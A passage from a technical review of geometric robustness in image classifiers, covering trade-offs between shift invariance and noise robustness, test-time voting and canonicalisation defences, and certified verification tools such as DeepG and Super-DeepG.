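Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, use a similar task but study random transformations instead of the worst one. Their special pixel never moves and matches the label with probability p. The other d pixels follow a fixed pattern of faint positive and negative values, multiplied by y, and the transformation shifts this pattern cyclically. If a is a classifier's accuracy under L∞ noise of up to 4/√d and s is its accuracy on randomly shifted pictures, their theorem amounts to

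$$a+\frac{1-p}{p}\,s\le 1$$

The severity of this conflict depends on p, the probability that the special pixel is right. At p = 0.55, a classifier with 90% accuracy on shifted pictures has at most 26% accuracy under noise. At p = 0.9, a classifier that uses only that pixel gets 90% on both, so little conflict remains. The proof applies an older trade-off between noise robustness and ordinary accuracy to the shifted copies. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* acknowledges a gap between the theorem and the gradual trade-off in the experiments.

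Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the loss of robustness to invariance itself. Suppose a linear classifier must give a picture and all its cyclic shifts the same label. The classifier's average score over all shifts depends only on the picture's total brightness, and its score on the worst shift can't be better than that average. The classifier with the widest margin between the classes therefore weights every pixel equally, so its score depends only on total brightness.

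Their example has two d-pixel pictures, one of a white dot (+1) and one of a black dot (−1), each on a grey background (0). Without the invariance requirement, a classifier can use the dot itself, and an attacker needs an L2 change of 1 to reach the class boundary. With the requirement, the attacker can subtract 1/d from every pixel of the white-dot picture, which brings the pixel total to zero with an L2 change of 1/√d. On a 32×32 picture, that is 0.03, or about 0.001 per pixel.

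Singla and colleagues extend this to infinitely wide two-layer networks trained on a picture and its negative. A fully connected network classifies a new picture by comparing it with the training picture, whereas a convolutional one with cyclic padding and global average pooling again uses only its total brightness. Finite-width networks trained on the two dots behaved as the theory predicts.

### What real networks do

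Kamath and colleagues tested their claim on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (64×64 pictures in 200 classes). As they trained networks on wider ranges of random rotations, up to 180 degrees either way, the networks' labels became more stable under rotation but less stable under L∞ noise. When they instead raised the L∞ budget in adversarial training, stability under rotation fell. The same held for group-equivariant networks.

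The table shows results for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 after L∞ adversarial training, with and without random rotations of up to 180 degrees. Noise accuracy is measured against PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Randomly rotated | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise | 79.6 | 32.5 | 45.1 |
| L∞ noise and rotations | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.1 |

Training with rotations raised accuracy on rotated pictures by 21 points and lowered it under noise by 12. Clean accuracy also fell by 25 points, so much of the loss under noise may come from the task being harder. The range of rotations included upside-down trucks, which is far wider than the usual 30 degrees. Training in two stages didn't help, because the second stage undid the gains of the first. Kamath and colleagues got a better balance by adding noise to already transformed pictures and gradually increasing both the transformations and the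 noise.

For the narrower range, the networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both attacks are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on noise alone scored 71.0% under noise, and one trained on movement alone scored about 83% under movement. If there were no trade-off, a single network could reach 71.0% against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two. The best network trained on both reached 65.7%. On MNIST it reached 83.8%, where 91.4% would have been possible without a trade-off. These losses of 5 to 8 points are far smaller than the near-exclusion in the toy model would suggest. Part of the loss may be a failure of training, since a network could recognise a moved CIFAR-10 picture by its black border and treat it separately, and theirs apparently didn't learn to.

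Singla and colleagues compare networks with more and less shift invariance, mostly without adversarial training. In their cleanest experiment, they trained single-layer networks with 28×28 filters on MNIST and changed only the cyclic padding. Without padding, each filter fits in only one place, so the network is fully connected; with 28 pixels of padding, it is nearly shift-invariant. Consistency rose from 18% to 98% with padding, and the more invariant networks were less robust to pixel noise.

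Singla and colleagues' comparisons on larger datasets are harder to interpret. AlexNet was both less consistent and more robust than newer convolutional networks, and vision transformers were less consistent and more robust than ResNets, but these networks differ in many other ways. They also found a case where invariance helps. When the training examples were sine and cosine waves, an attacker needed an average L2 change of 0.27 to fool the convolutional network and 0.13 to fool the fully connected one. Every shift of a wave is a mixture of its sine and cosine, so invariance adds no new directions that the classifier must handle. With random patterns, whose shifts point in almost every direction, the convolutional network was easier to fool (0.03, against 0.11 for the fully connected one).

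### Anti-aliasing points the other way

Better downsampling makes a network more shift invariant, and Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) found in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* that it also makes the network more robust to noise. Shift invariance therefore does not always weaken a network against noise. Their layer works like frequency pooling. One reason to expect a benefit is that aliasing can turn fine noise into a broad change. Noise that alternates between +8 and −8 from one position to the next becomes a constant +8 when a layer keeps every second value, whereas an exact filter removes it first.

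In a ResNet-18 variant trained normally on CIFAR-10, the new layer raised consistency under shifts from 86.5% to 94.5%. It also raised accuracy under PGD noise of 1/255 from 7.2% to 10.0%, but the network still misclassified 90% of the attacked images.

FGSM training had the larger effect. It is fast but prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. The table shows the same kind of network after FGSM training with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

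| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.8 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| Original, training stopped early | 82.9 | 61.7 | 3.8 |
| Blurred pooling | 86.2 | 78.4 | 0.1 |
| Alias-free | 84.8 | 58.3 | 36.7 |

Each pass over the training data took about 1.3 times as long with alias-free pooling and over four times as long with PGD training. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with alias-free pooling and FGSM training had 27.3% accuracy under noise of 4/255, slightly above an earlier FGSM-trained network (26.2%) but below the best PGD-trained network in the comparison (35.0%).

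Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, likewise report that reducing aliasing makes classifiers more robust, and that combining this with adversarial training improves robustness to L2 attacks with little or no loss against L∞ attacks. Aliasing doesn't fully explain catastrophic overfitting, though. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports that removing a few of the highest frequencies from CIFAR-10 images was enough to prevent it at 8/255, but that the features causing it did not always come from high frequencies or aliasing.

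### How far the findings conflict

The results of Singla and colleagues and Grabinski and colleagues conflict only if every kind of shift invariance has the same effect. The padding experiment goes from a network with almost no shift invariance to one that ignores position entirely and so must discard information that could separate the classes. Alias-free pooling starts from a network that is already convolutional and removes errors that depend on how an object lines up with the sampling grid. Those errors carry no useful information, so removing them need not narrow the margin. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither group tested it.

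None of this contradicts the theorem of Yang and colleagues that robustness to movement need not reduce clean accuracy, since clean accuracy is different from accuracy under pixel noise.

The evidence on trained networks is also small in scale. The grid searches on L∞-trained networks cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Kamath and colleagues went no further than Tiny ImageNet. Grabinski and colleagues trained on full ImageNet but measured shift consistency only on CIFAR-10, for networks without adversarial training. These results therefore can't be extrapolated to current large models. Checking one with the usual grid search on about 1,000 images would take little computation.

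## Averaging or choosing views at test time

Some defences leave the trained network unchanged and alter its input at test time. They either classify several slightly rotated or shifted copies of the image and combine the predictions, or use a fixed rule to choose a single copy to classify.

### Majority voting

Engstrom and colleagues based a defence on the fact that networks are much more accurate under a random transformation than under the worst one:

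1. Take the incoming picture, which an attacker may already have rotated and shifted.
2. Make a small number of copies, each with a random rotation of up to 15 degrees and random shifts of up to 5% of the picture's size.
3. Classify every copy.
4. Output the label that occurs most often.

The table shows grid accuracy with and without voting for the networks from the training experiments. The attacker has the usual limits of 30 degrees for rotation and about 10% of the image width for translation.

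| Training | MNIST, one view | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, one view | CIFAR-10, vote | ImageNet, one view | ImageNet, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Random, usual range | 95.8 | 95.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| Random, wider range | 97.0 | 97.7 | 61.7 | 76.5 | 33.9 | 47.0 |
| Worst of ten, usual range | 97.3 | 97.0 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
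| Worst of ten, wider range | 97.9 | 98.5 | 71.2 | 81.5 | 50.2 | 56.2 |

Voting combined with worst-of-ten training gives the best result on each dataset: 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. But voting lowers the standard MNIST network's accuracy from 26% to 19%, and the standard CIFAR-10 network still fails on 92% of the pictures with voting.

Voting can reduce accuracy because it favors whichever label most views receive. If there are two possible labels and each view is independently right 60% of the time, a vote over 11 views is right 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 views is right 98% of the time. If each view is right only 40% of the time, the votes are right 25% and 2% of the time. Voting therefore corrects the prediction when the attacker has found an isolated bad angle, but not when that angle lies in the middle of a wide range of bad angles.

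The attacker can also push some of the copies outside the range the network was trained on. Engstrom and colleagues note that if the attacker rotates a picture by 30 degrees, the defence may classify copies rotated by up to 45. Half the copies then lie beyond 30 degrees, the usual training limit, but only a sixth lie beyond 40, the wider limit. This probably explains why, on MNIST, voting slightly hurt both networks trained on the usual range and slightly helped both trained on the wider one.

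On unmodified pictures, voting lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4% because it replaced upright pictures with tilted ones. It raised the accuracy of the ImageNet network trained with random augmentation from 66.0% to 72.4%, which fits the earlier finding that this network did better on moved pictures than on upright ones.

### Randomness and repeated queries

A vote over randomly chosen views can give different answers to the same picture, so an attacker can resend the picture until the classifier gets it wrong. If the defence gives the right label with probability p each time, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 99%, the chance that it labels the picture correctly 100 times in a row is only 37%.

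Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor". They tested it on randomised smoothing, a related defence that takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on copies of the picture with random pixel noise. With fresh noise for every query, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the attacker repeated the same picture, even when each vote used 100 copies. When they fixed the random seed, so that every query used the same noise, repetition did not help the attacker. On average over seeds, the fixed version is as accurate on a single query as the version with fresh noise.

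The benefit of voting comes mainly from combining several views, not from choosing them at random. When Lucas and colleagues attacked the random and non-random versions of the smoothing defence with gradients, the two were equally robust once each vote used about five copies. Randomness mattered more for another defence, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise. Hiding the noise from the attacker evidently made that attack harder, but the defence kept most of its robustness with a fixed pattern.

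Fixing the random seed doesn't stop an attacker from running a grid search for a rotation at which most of the fixed views are wrong. But it makes the defence deterministic, so its grid accuracy has a clear meaning. If the views were instead redrawn at each of the 775 grid points, a picture with a 99.9% chance of a correct vote at each point would be classified correctly at all of them only 46% of the time.

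*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that testers first fix the randomness, check that their attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness. It also warns that a huge number of possible random choices may not make a defence much harder to attack, because an input that fools the network under a moderate number of them often fools it under new ones too. To attack a defence that votes over views, a tester would therefore look for the rotation and shift that make the network misclassify the largest share of sampled views.

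### Crop selection

Voting gives no guarantee, but a careful choice of one view can. Shifman and Weiss developed a method called Robust Inference by Crop Selection for crop shifts. For an n×n picture and a network that classifies k×k pictures, it works as follows:

1. Compute a score for every k×k crop, using a fixed function of the pixels in the crop.
2. Discard any crop that lies at the edge of the set of positions or doesn't score higher than its eight neighbours.
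3. Choose the remaining crop with the highest score.
4. Classify only that crop.

When the camera moves by one pixel, almost all the old crops are still in the image, shifted by one pixel. Their pixels haven't changed, so their scores haven't either. The network therefore receives the same input as before, unless the highest-scoring crop has left the image or a new crop scores higher.

The score doesn't need to find the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed filter of random numbers, adds up the results and takes the remainder after division by a constant. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to bright or dark blobs. The theorem assumes a score whose maximum is equally likely to be at any position. Let m = n − k + 1 be the number of crop positions along each axis. If the attacker may shift the picture by up to Δ pixels in each direction, then for any network

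$$P(\text{attacker changes the output})\le 1-\left(\frac{m-2\Delta}{m+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

The proof counts crops. For 224-pixel crops of a 256-pixel picture, there are 33 positions along each axis. With shifts of up to one pixel, the attacker can bring 35 × 35 = 1,225 different crops into view, and 31 × 31 = 961 of them are present in every shifted version. If the highest-scoring of the 1,225 is one of these 961, every version of the picture leads to the same choice. This happens with a probability of 961/1,225, or 78.4%, so the attacker succeeds for at most 21.6% of pictures. (The rule against crops at the edge removes two positions along each axis, and the same count then gives 22.8%.)

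Even an unprotected ResNet-50 stays below the 21.6% bound, changing its label for only 13.5% of pictures under the worst one-pixel crop shift. But the bound also covers the network's internal representation, whose nearest neighbour changed for 54% of pictures in the same test. Smaller crops make the bound stronger because they leave more positions to choose from. It is 7.2% with 150-pixel crops of a 256-pixel picture and 9.0% with the 140-pixel crops of 224-pixel pictures that Shifman and Weiss used in their experiments. Larger shifts weaken it quickly. For shifts of up to nine pixels, it is 58% with the Shifman and Weiss crops and 91% with 224-pixel crops of a 256-pixel picture.

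The table gives results for the Mexican hat filter on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures as before. The stability columns show the percentage of pictures whose label or nearest neighbour stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift.

| Network | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, selected crop | Label, plain | Label, selected crop | Neighbour, plain | Neighbour, selected crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
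| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 62.4 | 95.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 78.9 | 94.4 | 98.5 | 65.6 | 95.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 72.9 | 89.8 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 94.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 65.8 | 85.4 | 97.8 | 57.0 | 94.6 |

Shifman and Weiss summarise the DINOv2 result as fewer than 5% of pictures fooled and about one point of accuracy lost. The 5% is the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour changed. The label changed for only 1.2% of pictures, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points, or 1.5 with the random filter. All the networks do better than the bound because they often give the same answer even when the selected crop changes.

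Whether crop selection is worthwhile depends on the network. DINOv2's worst-case accuracy under one-pixel shifts is at least 81.2% with crop selection and at least 77.6% without it. ConvNeXt-L's is at most 78.9% with crop selection and at least 77.8% without it, so the method raises its accuracy by about one point at best and may lower it by several.

The method extends to cyclic shifts if the crops may wrap around the image edges. A whole-pixel cyclic shift then leaves the set of crops unchanged, so the method always selects the same one. With this version, DINOv2's predicted labels never changed under such shifts on the full ImageNet validation set, and its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.1% without the method. Neither version covers fractional shifts or rotations, which change the pixel values inside every crop and therefore the scores.

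### Turning the picture to a standard pose

Canonicalisation applies the same idea to rotation. It turns every picture to a standard pose and classifies the result. One way to find this pose is to define an energy E, a score that is low for typical pictures, and try a set 𝒯 of transformations:

$$t^*=\arg\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}E(t(x)),\qquad \text{label}=f(t^*(x))$$

If 𝒯 contains the four quarter turns, a picture and its copy turned by 90 degrees produce the same four candidates. Choosing the one with the lowest energy gives the same result for both, whatever the energy function, unless there is a tie. For small angles, this argument fails unless the search is very fine. With eight angles 45 degrees apart, a 10-degree rotation moves all the candidates by 10 degrees, and even the best of them can be tilted by up to 22.5 degrees. A method can therefore work well for sideways or upside-down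 pictures but do little against the usual attack.

A small network can also learn to estimate the pose. In *CP²*, van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers (2025) placed such a network in front of a frozen ResNet-50. They trained it to output "no rotation" for ordinary pictures. Because the network is equivariant, rotating a picture changes the estimate by the same rotation. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

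| | Upright | Random quarter turns | Random multiples of 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 71.7 | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Retrained on multiples of 45 degrees | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.8 |
| Pose network for quarter turns | 65.4 | 65.4 | 48.2 |
| Pose network for multiples of 45 degrees | – | 65.5 | 63.9 |

The pose network does slightly better than retraining with augmentation but loses 6 points on upright pictures. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, both pose networks identified the right rotation for only about 87% of pictures. Some of these errors are harmless because the classifier tolerates a small tilt. The network for quarter turns loses 17 points on angles outside its training set. Van der Linden and colleagues expect the pose to be most ambiguous halfway between two learned angles.

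*Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* estimates a continuous angle instead. Its module shares the first layers of a vision transformer, adds two small layers, and predicts rotation, shift, scale and shear separately, each within fixed limits that stop it from learning useless corrections, such as shrinking the picture to almost nothing. In front of a frozen ViT, it raised accuracy on rotated handwritten digits from 53.0% to 96.1% and lowered it by about 2 points on upright ones. For every digit, it repaired a far larger share of errors than it spoiled of correct answers. The digit 2 fared worst, with 4,510 of 4,991 errors repaired and 372 of 4,297 correct answers spoiled.

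### When the pose estimate is unstable

A canonicaliser moves part of the problem from the classifier to the pose estimate. Suppose it picks the view with the lowest energy, and a picture has an energy of 0.50 upright and 0.51 after a quarter turn. If a slight rotation blurs the picture enough to raise the first value by 0.02, the method chooses the sideways view, and the classifier receives the picture turned on its side. An attacker can search for such jumps as they search for label changes.

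Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, acknowledge that their scores, which measure how unlike the training data a picture is, may be lowest at several unrelated poses. They give up the formal guarantee and rely on experiments. On ImageNet objects pasted onto backgrounds at various angles, a ResNet-50 alone was 48.0% accurate. Averaging its predictions over 16 rotations gave 54.9%, and choosing among 17 rotations by the distance to stored training features gave 60.7%. Choosing by the classifier's own scores gave only 48.3%, so the choice of score matters a great deal.

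Always searching for a better pose also lowers accuracy on pictures that need no correction. On unmodified MNIST digits, this method was 95.1% accurate, compared with 99.2% for a network trained with augmentation. Lindner and colleagues therefore add a gate, which starts a search only if the picture looks unusual and accepts the new pose only if it looks more typical. This recovers most of the lost accuracy. But the gate may be a weakness against small rotations, since a photograph tilted by 5 degrees can look ordinary enough to pass without correction and still fool the classifier.

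*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger models to score how typical each view is. It combines scores from CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The paper also notes that an invariant answer can be wrong, because the classifier may handle the chosen view badly.

The spatial transformer can also account for uncertainty about the pose. It predicts a spread for each parameter of the correction, draws several corrections and averages the classifier's predictions over them, which amounts to a vote centred on the estimated pose. Its pose estimates were generally less certain for digits that the classifier got wrong. On some medical images, though, the module predicted nearly the same correction for every image, a problem that averaging can't fix.

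### What each method costs

The table compares the work per picture. An ordinary classifier needs one forward pass.

| Method | Passes through the classifier | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over n copies | n | None |
| Crop selection | 1 | One filter response for each of 7,225 crops (140-pixel crops, 224-pixel picture) |
| Learned pose network | 1 | One pass through a network with 1 to 2 million weights |
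| Spatial transformer with N samples | N | One pass through the shared early layers and the pose module |
| Search over 17 rotations | 17 | Comparison with stored training features |
| Search over rotation, scale and shear | About 60 | The same |
| Search over 8 rotations with CLIP and Stable Diffusion | 1 | 8 passes through CLIP and 40 to 80 through the image generator |

Singhal and colleagues typically need 50 to 100 evaluations for continuous transformations, instead of 8. Of the methods here, only crop selection and the learned pose network add little computation to a single classification.

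These defences also make a grid search slower. Testing one picture at all 775 grid points takes 7,750 passes if the defence votes over ten copies, and 46,500 if it runs a 60-pass search on each input. At 2,000 passes a second, testing 1,000 pictures against the 60-pass defence would take about six and a half hours, which is practical. The accuracies quoted above for canonicalisation are averages over rotated pictures, so they can't replace this test.

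## Proving robustness over a continuous range

A grid search that finds no errors doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a harmful angle may lie between two grid points. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program has proved that the network gives the correct label under every transformation in a continuous range. The true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and grid accuracy. If certified accuracy is 60% and grid accuracy is 70% for the same network and range, 10% of the images are undecided, because the grid search found no error and the program found no proof.

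### When checking every case is enough

Whole-pixel shifts need no special method because any range contains finitely many of them, so a tester can run the network on each one, as in the earlier test of the XCiT transformers.

Even a continuous range of rotations produces finitely many different pictures if the software fills each pixel by copying the nearest original pixel instead of averaging four. The rotated picture then changes only at angles where the nearest original pixel changes for some position. For a 224×224 picture and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, there are roughly 100,000 such angles. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) reports that a 2017 method for checking each of these pictures took 714 seconds per ImageNet picture for that range.

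With bilinear interpolation, even a tiny change in angle or shift changes the pixel values, so there are infinitely many images to check. Testing a finer grid of angles and shifts can't prove robustness without a limit on how fast the network's scores can change between grid points. GeoRobust only estimates this limit from the slopes it has measured. The limit is hard to calculate for a whole network, but it is easy to calculate how fast a single pixel can change, because its value follows a short formula.

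### One pixel as the picture turns

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a tool called DeepG on this idea. As a picture turns, the value at one fixed place in the frame traces a curve. DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines, which a verification program can handle. It finds the lower line as follows:

1. Choose some angles and compute the pixel's value at each.
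2. Find the straight line that stays below all these values with the smallest average gap.
3. Calculate how far the line could rise above the curve at angles in between.
4. Lower the line by that amount.

The upper line works the same way. In the paper's example, the pixel is part of a handwritten digit rotated by up to 45 degrees (0.785 radians). DeepG samples five angles and gets the lower line 1.07 − 0.90θ. The last column of the table shows an angle that DeepG did not sample.

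| Angle θ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.785 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| First line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Corrected line | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The first line is wrong at 45 degrees, where it lies above the pixel's true value. Step 3 has to catch such errors without checking every angle. Let f(θ) be the height of the line above the curve, which is positive where the line is wrong. If f can't change by more than L per radian, then on a piece of the range with midpoint m and width w,

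$$f(\theta)\le f(m)+\frac{Lw}{2}$$

DeepG calculates a Lipschitz constant L for each piece from the interpolation formula. If L is 3 and the line lies 0.05 below the curve at the midpoint of a piece 0.2 radians wide, the line could be at most 0.25 too high anywhere on that piece. Narrower pieces give tighter limits, so DeepG keeps splitting the piece with the highest limit until its estimate of the largest error is within a set tolerance. In the example, it finds a largest error of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90θ.

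Balunović and colleagues prove that the lines approach the best possible pair as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks. In practice, few samples are enough. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with a 5% change in size, lines computed from 100 samples per pixel certified 96.5% of the images and took 1.2 seconds to compute. Using 10,000 samples and a much smaller tolerance raised the certified share to 98.2% but increased the time to 46 seconds.

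### From pixels to a label

A verifier then passes the lines through the network layer by layer. The lines preserve how each pixel depends on the angle, which simpler methods lose. Suppose a filter adds two pixels and, as the picture turns, one brightens from 0 to 1 while the other darkens from 1 to 0 at the same rate. Their sum is always 1. Interval bounds record only each pixel's lowest and highest values, so they allow any sum from 0 to 2. Linear bounds record θ and 1 − θ (with θ scaled to run from 0 to 1), which add up to 1.

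ReLUs bring some of the looseness back. If the input of a ReLU can be anything from −1 to 3, the verifier replaces the bent function with the region below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). At an input of 0, this line allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0, and such errors add up over many layers.

At the end, the verifier has a lower and an upper bound on the score of every class. It certifies the picture if the lower bound for the correct class c is above the upper bound for every other class i:

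$$\min_{i\neq c}\left\{\underline{f_c}-\overline{f_i}\right\}>0$$

When this condition holds, no angle in the range can change the label. A network that fails it may still be robust, because the bounds may be too loose.

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with interval bounds on 100 images per dataset. The percentages in the table are out of the images that the network classified correctly without any transformation. The attack tries 100 random transformations.

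| Dataset and range | Attack succeeds | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with 2% shear | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

For all but 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, either the attack finds a rotation of up to 10 degrees that causes a misclassification or the proof shows that none exists. For MNIST shifts, 22% of the images remain undecided, which could mean that the attack is weak or that the bounds are loose. The two-parameter ranges are harder, although they look small.

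Balunović and colleagues also tested deriving linear bounds for each addition and multiplication in the transformation separately, instead of treating the whole transformation as one curve, as DeepG does. With shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, the separate bounds certified 14% of the images and DeepG certified 90%.

### Splitting the range

Two straight lines bound a curve loosely over 60 degrees but quite tightly over one degree. Halving the interval reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter where the curve is smooth, but only to half at the kinks that bilinear interpolation causes. Narrow intervals also leave fewer ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative, which are the only ones the verifier approximates.

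The deterministic tools all divide the range into intervals and prove separately that the label holds throughout each one. An image is certified only if the proof succeeds for every interval. On an MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98%, DeepG certified 86% of the images for rotations of up to 30 degrees with 6-degree intervals. With 1-degree intervals, it certified all 98% that the network classified correctly.

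For one parameter, the number of intervals grows in proportion to the range, and each extra parameter multiplies that number. For example, intervals of 0.2 pixels divide shifts of up to one pixel in each direction into 100 small squares. A fast method can therefore outperform a more precise but slower one by using narrower intervals in the same time.

### Faster successors to DeepG

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) compares the later tools. Semantify-NN and FGV give up precision for speed. They bound each operation in the transformation (cosine, sine, maximum and so on), mostly with intervals, and then split the range very finely.

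*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) extends DeepG's sampling and Lipschitz steps to bounds made of several straight pieces, which follow a curve more closely than a single straight bound. The verifier then needs a mixed-integer programming solver, which scales poorly to large networks. With intervals of 6 degrees on MNIST, the method certified 91% of the images and took 28.3 seconds per image.

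Cohen and colleagues' own tool, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's linear bounds but computes them differently. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise the program could raise it and reduce the average gap. With one parameter, it passes through two samples. In the example above, the line passes through the samples at 0.1 and 0.7 radians, so its slope is (0.44 − 0.98)/0.6, or −0.90. DeepG finds this line with a linear-programming solver, one pixel at a time. Super-DeepG tries every sample as a touching point and calculates the best slope for each, processing all pixels at once on a graphics processor.

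It also replaces the step-by-step splitting in the Lipschitz correction with a fixed number of equal pieces. The largest Lipschitz constant for rotation among the MNIST test images was 29 per radian, or about half the full brightness range per degree. For an interval of 1 degree, about 250 pieces are enough to reduce the correction's tolerance to 0.001.

The table shows the percentage of the first 100 test images that each tool certified and the time per image.

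| Dataset and range | Clean accuracy | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98 | 98 (211 s) | 98 (0.40 s) |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 99 | 98 (461 s) | 98 (1.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74 | 65 (2,390 s) | 65 (7.6 s) |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 59 | – | 18 (3.7 s) |

Super-DeepG gave the same CIFAR-10 result in 1.9 seconds with only 10 samples per pixel. Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. However, the work can only run on a graphics card because of the new formulas.

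The MNIST rotation result is the best possible, because certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The Tiny ImageNet result is much weaker, although its range is six times narrower and Super-DeepG used intervals of only 0.02 degrees. The 18% was measured on 100 test images, so it could easily be off by several points.

How FGV compares with Super-DeepG depends on the network. On a CIFAR-10 network trained specifically for FGV, both methods certified 63% of the images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, in about one second per image. FGV needed 100,000 intervals for this and Super-DeepG 1,600. On a network without such training, FGV certified at most 23%, even after 443 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

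### Training networks that are easier to certify

A network can resist every attack and still be hard to certify, so the training method matters for certification as well as robustness. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tried to certify each version against shifts of up to 2 pixels. In the table, augmentation means random shifts of up to 4 pixels, and the last two columns are percentages of the correctly classified images.

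| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeds | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7 | 52.0 | 12.0 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 4.0 | 46.5 |
| L∞ noise (PGD) | 98.9 | 45.5 | 20.2 |
| L∞ noise and augmentation | 99.1 | 1.0 | 77.0 |

Adding noise to augmentation reduced the attack's success by only 3 percentage points but raised the share of images certified by 30. Noise training alone hardly helped against the attack, as in the earlier grid searches on noise-trained networks. Noise helps certification because the gap between DeepG's upper and lower linear bounds acts like noise on every pixel, so a network that tolerates noise also tolerates loose bounds.

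Another method, DiffAI, trains networks directly on guaranteed bounds for pixel noise. Combined with augmentation, it reached 66.0%. It helped more when the proof used cruder interval bounds, which certified 42% of the images for the network trained this way and none for the other combination.

Training against bounds can greatly reduce accuracy. Balunović and colleagues used DeepG to certify two larger CIFAR-10 networks against rotations of up to 2 degrees. The first, trained with PGD noise, was 83.8% accurate, and DeepG certified 91.1% of its correct predictions. The second, a ResNet-18 trained against bounds with DiffAI, was only 40.2% accurate, with 82.2% of its correct predictions certified. DeepG took about 9 minutes per image for the first network and 28 for the second.

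Certified training for geometric changes uses bounds on the transformed images themselves. On Tiny ImageNet, the network trained this way for FGV had a clean accuracy of 26%, compared with 59% for the network without geometric training in the table above. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 13% of all images with the geometrically trained network and 18% with the other. Certified training raised the share of correct predictions that could be certified from less than a third to half, but fewer images were certified overall because the network classified far fewer correctly.

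### Smoothing over the angle

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on the inside of the network, so it works for networks of any size. Fischer and colleagues apply it to the angle instead of the pixels. It resembles the majority vote over random views, but the angles come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}_{\beta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)}\left(f(\psi_\beta(x))=c\right)$$

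Here ψ_β turns the picture by β, f is the network, and g returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B. The label that g returns then stays the same for every further rotation of up to

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 30 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius r is 38 degrees.

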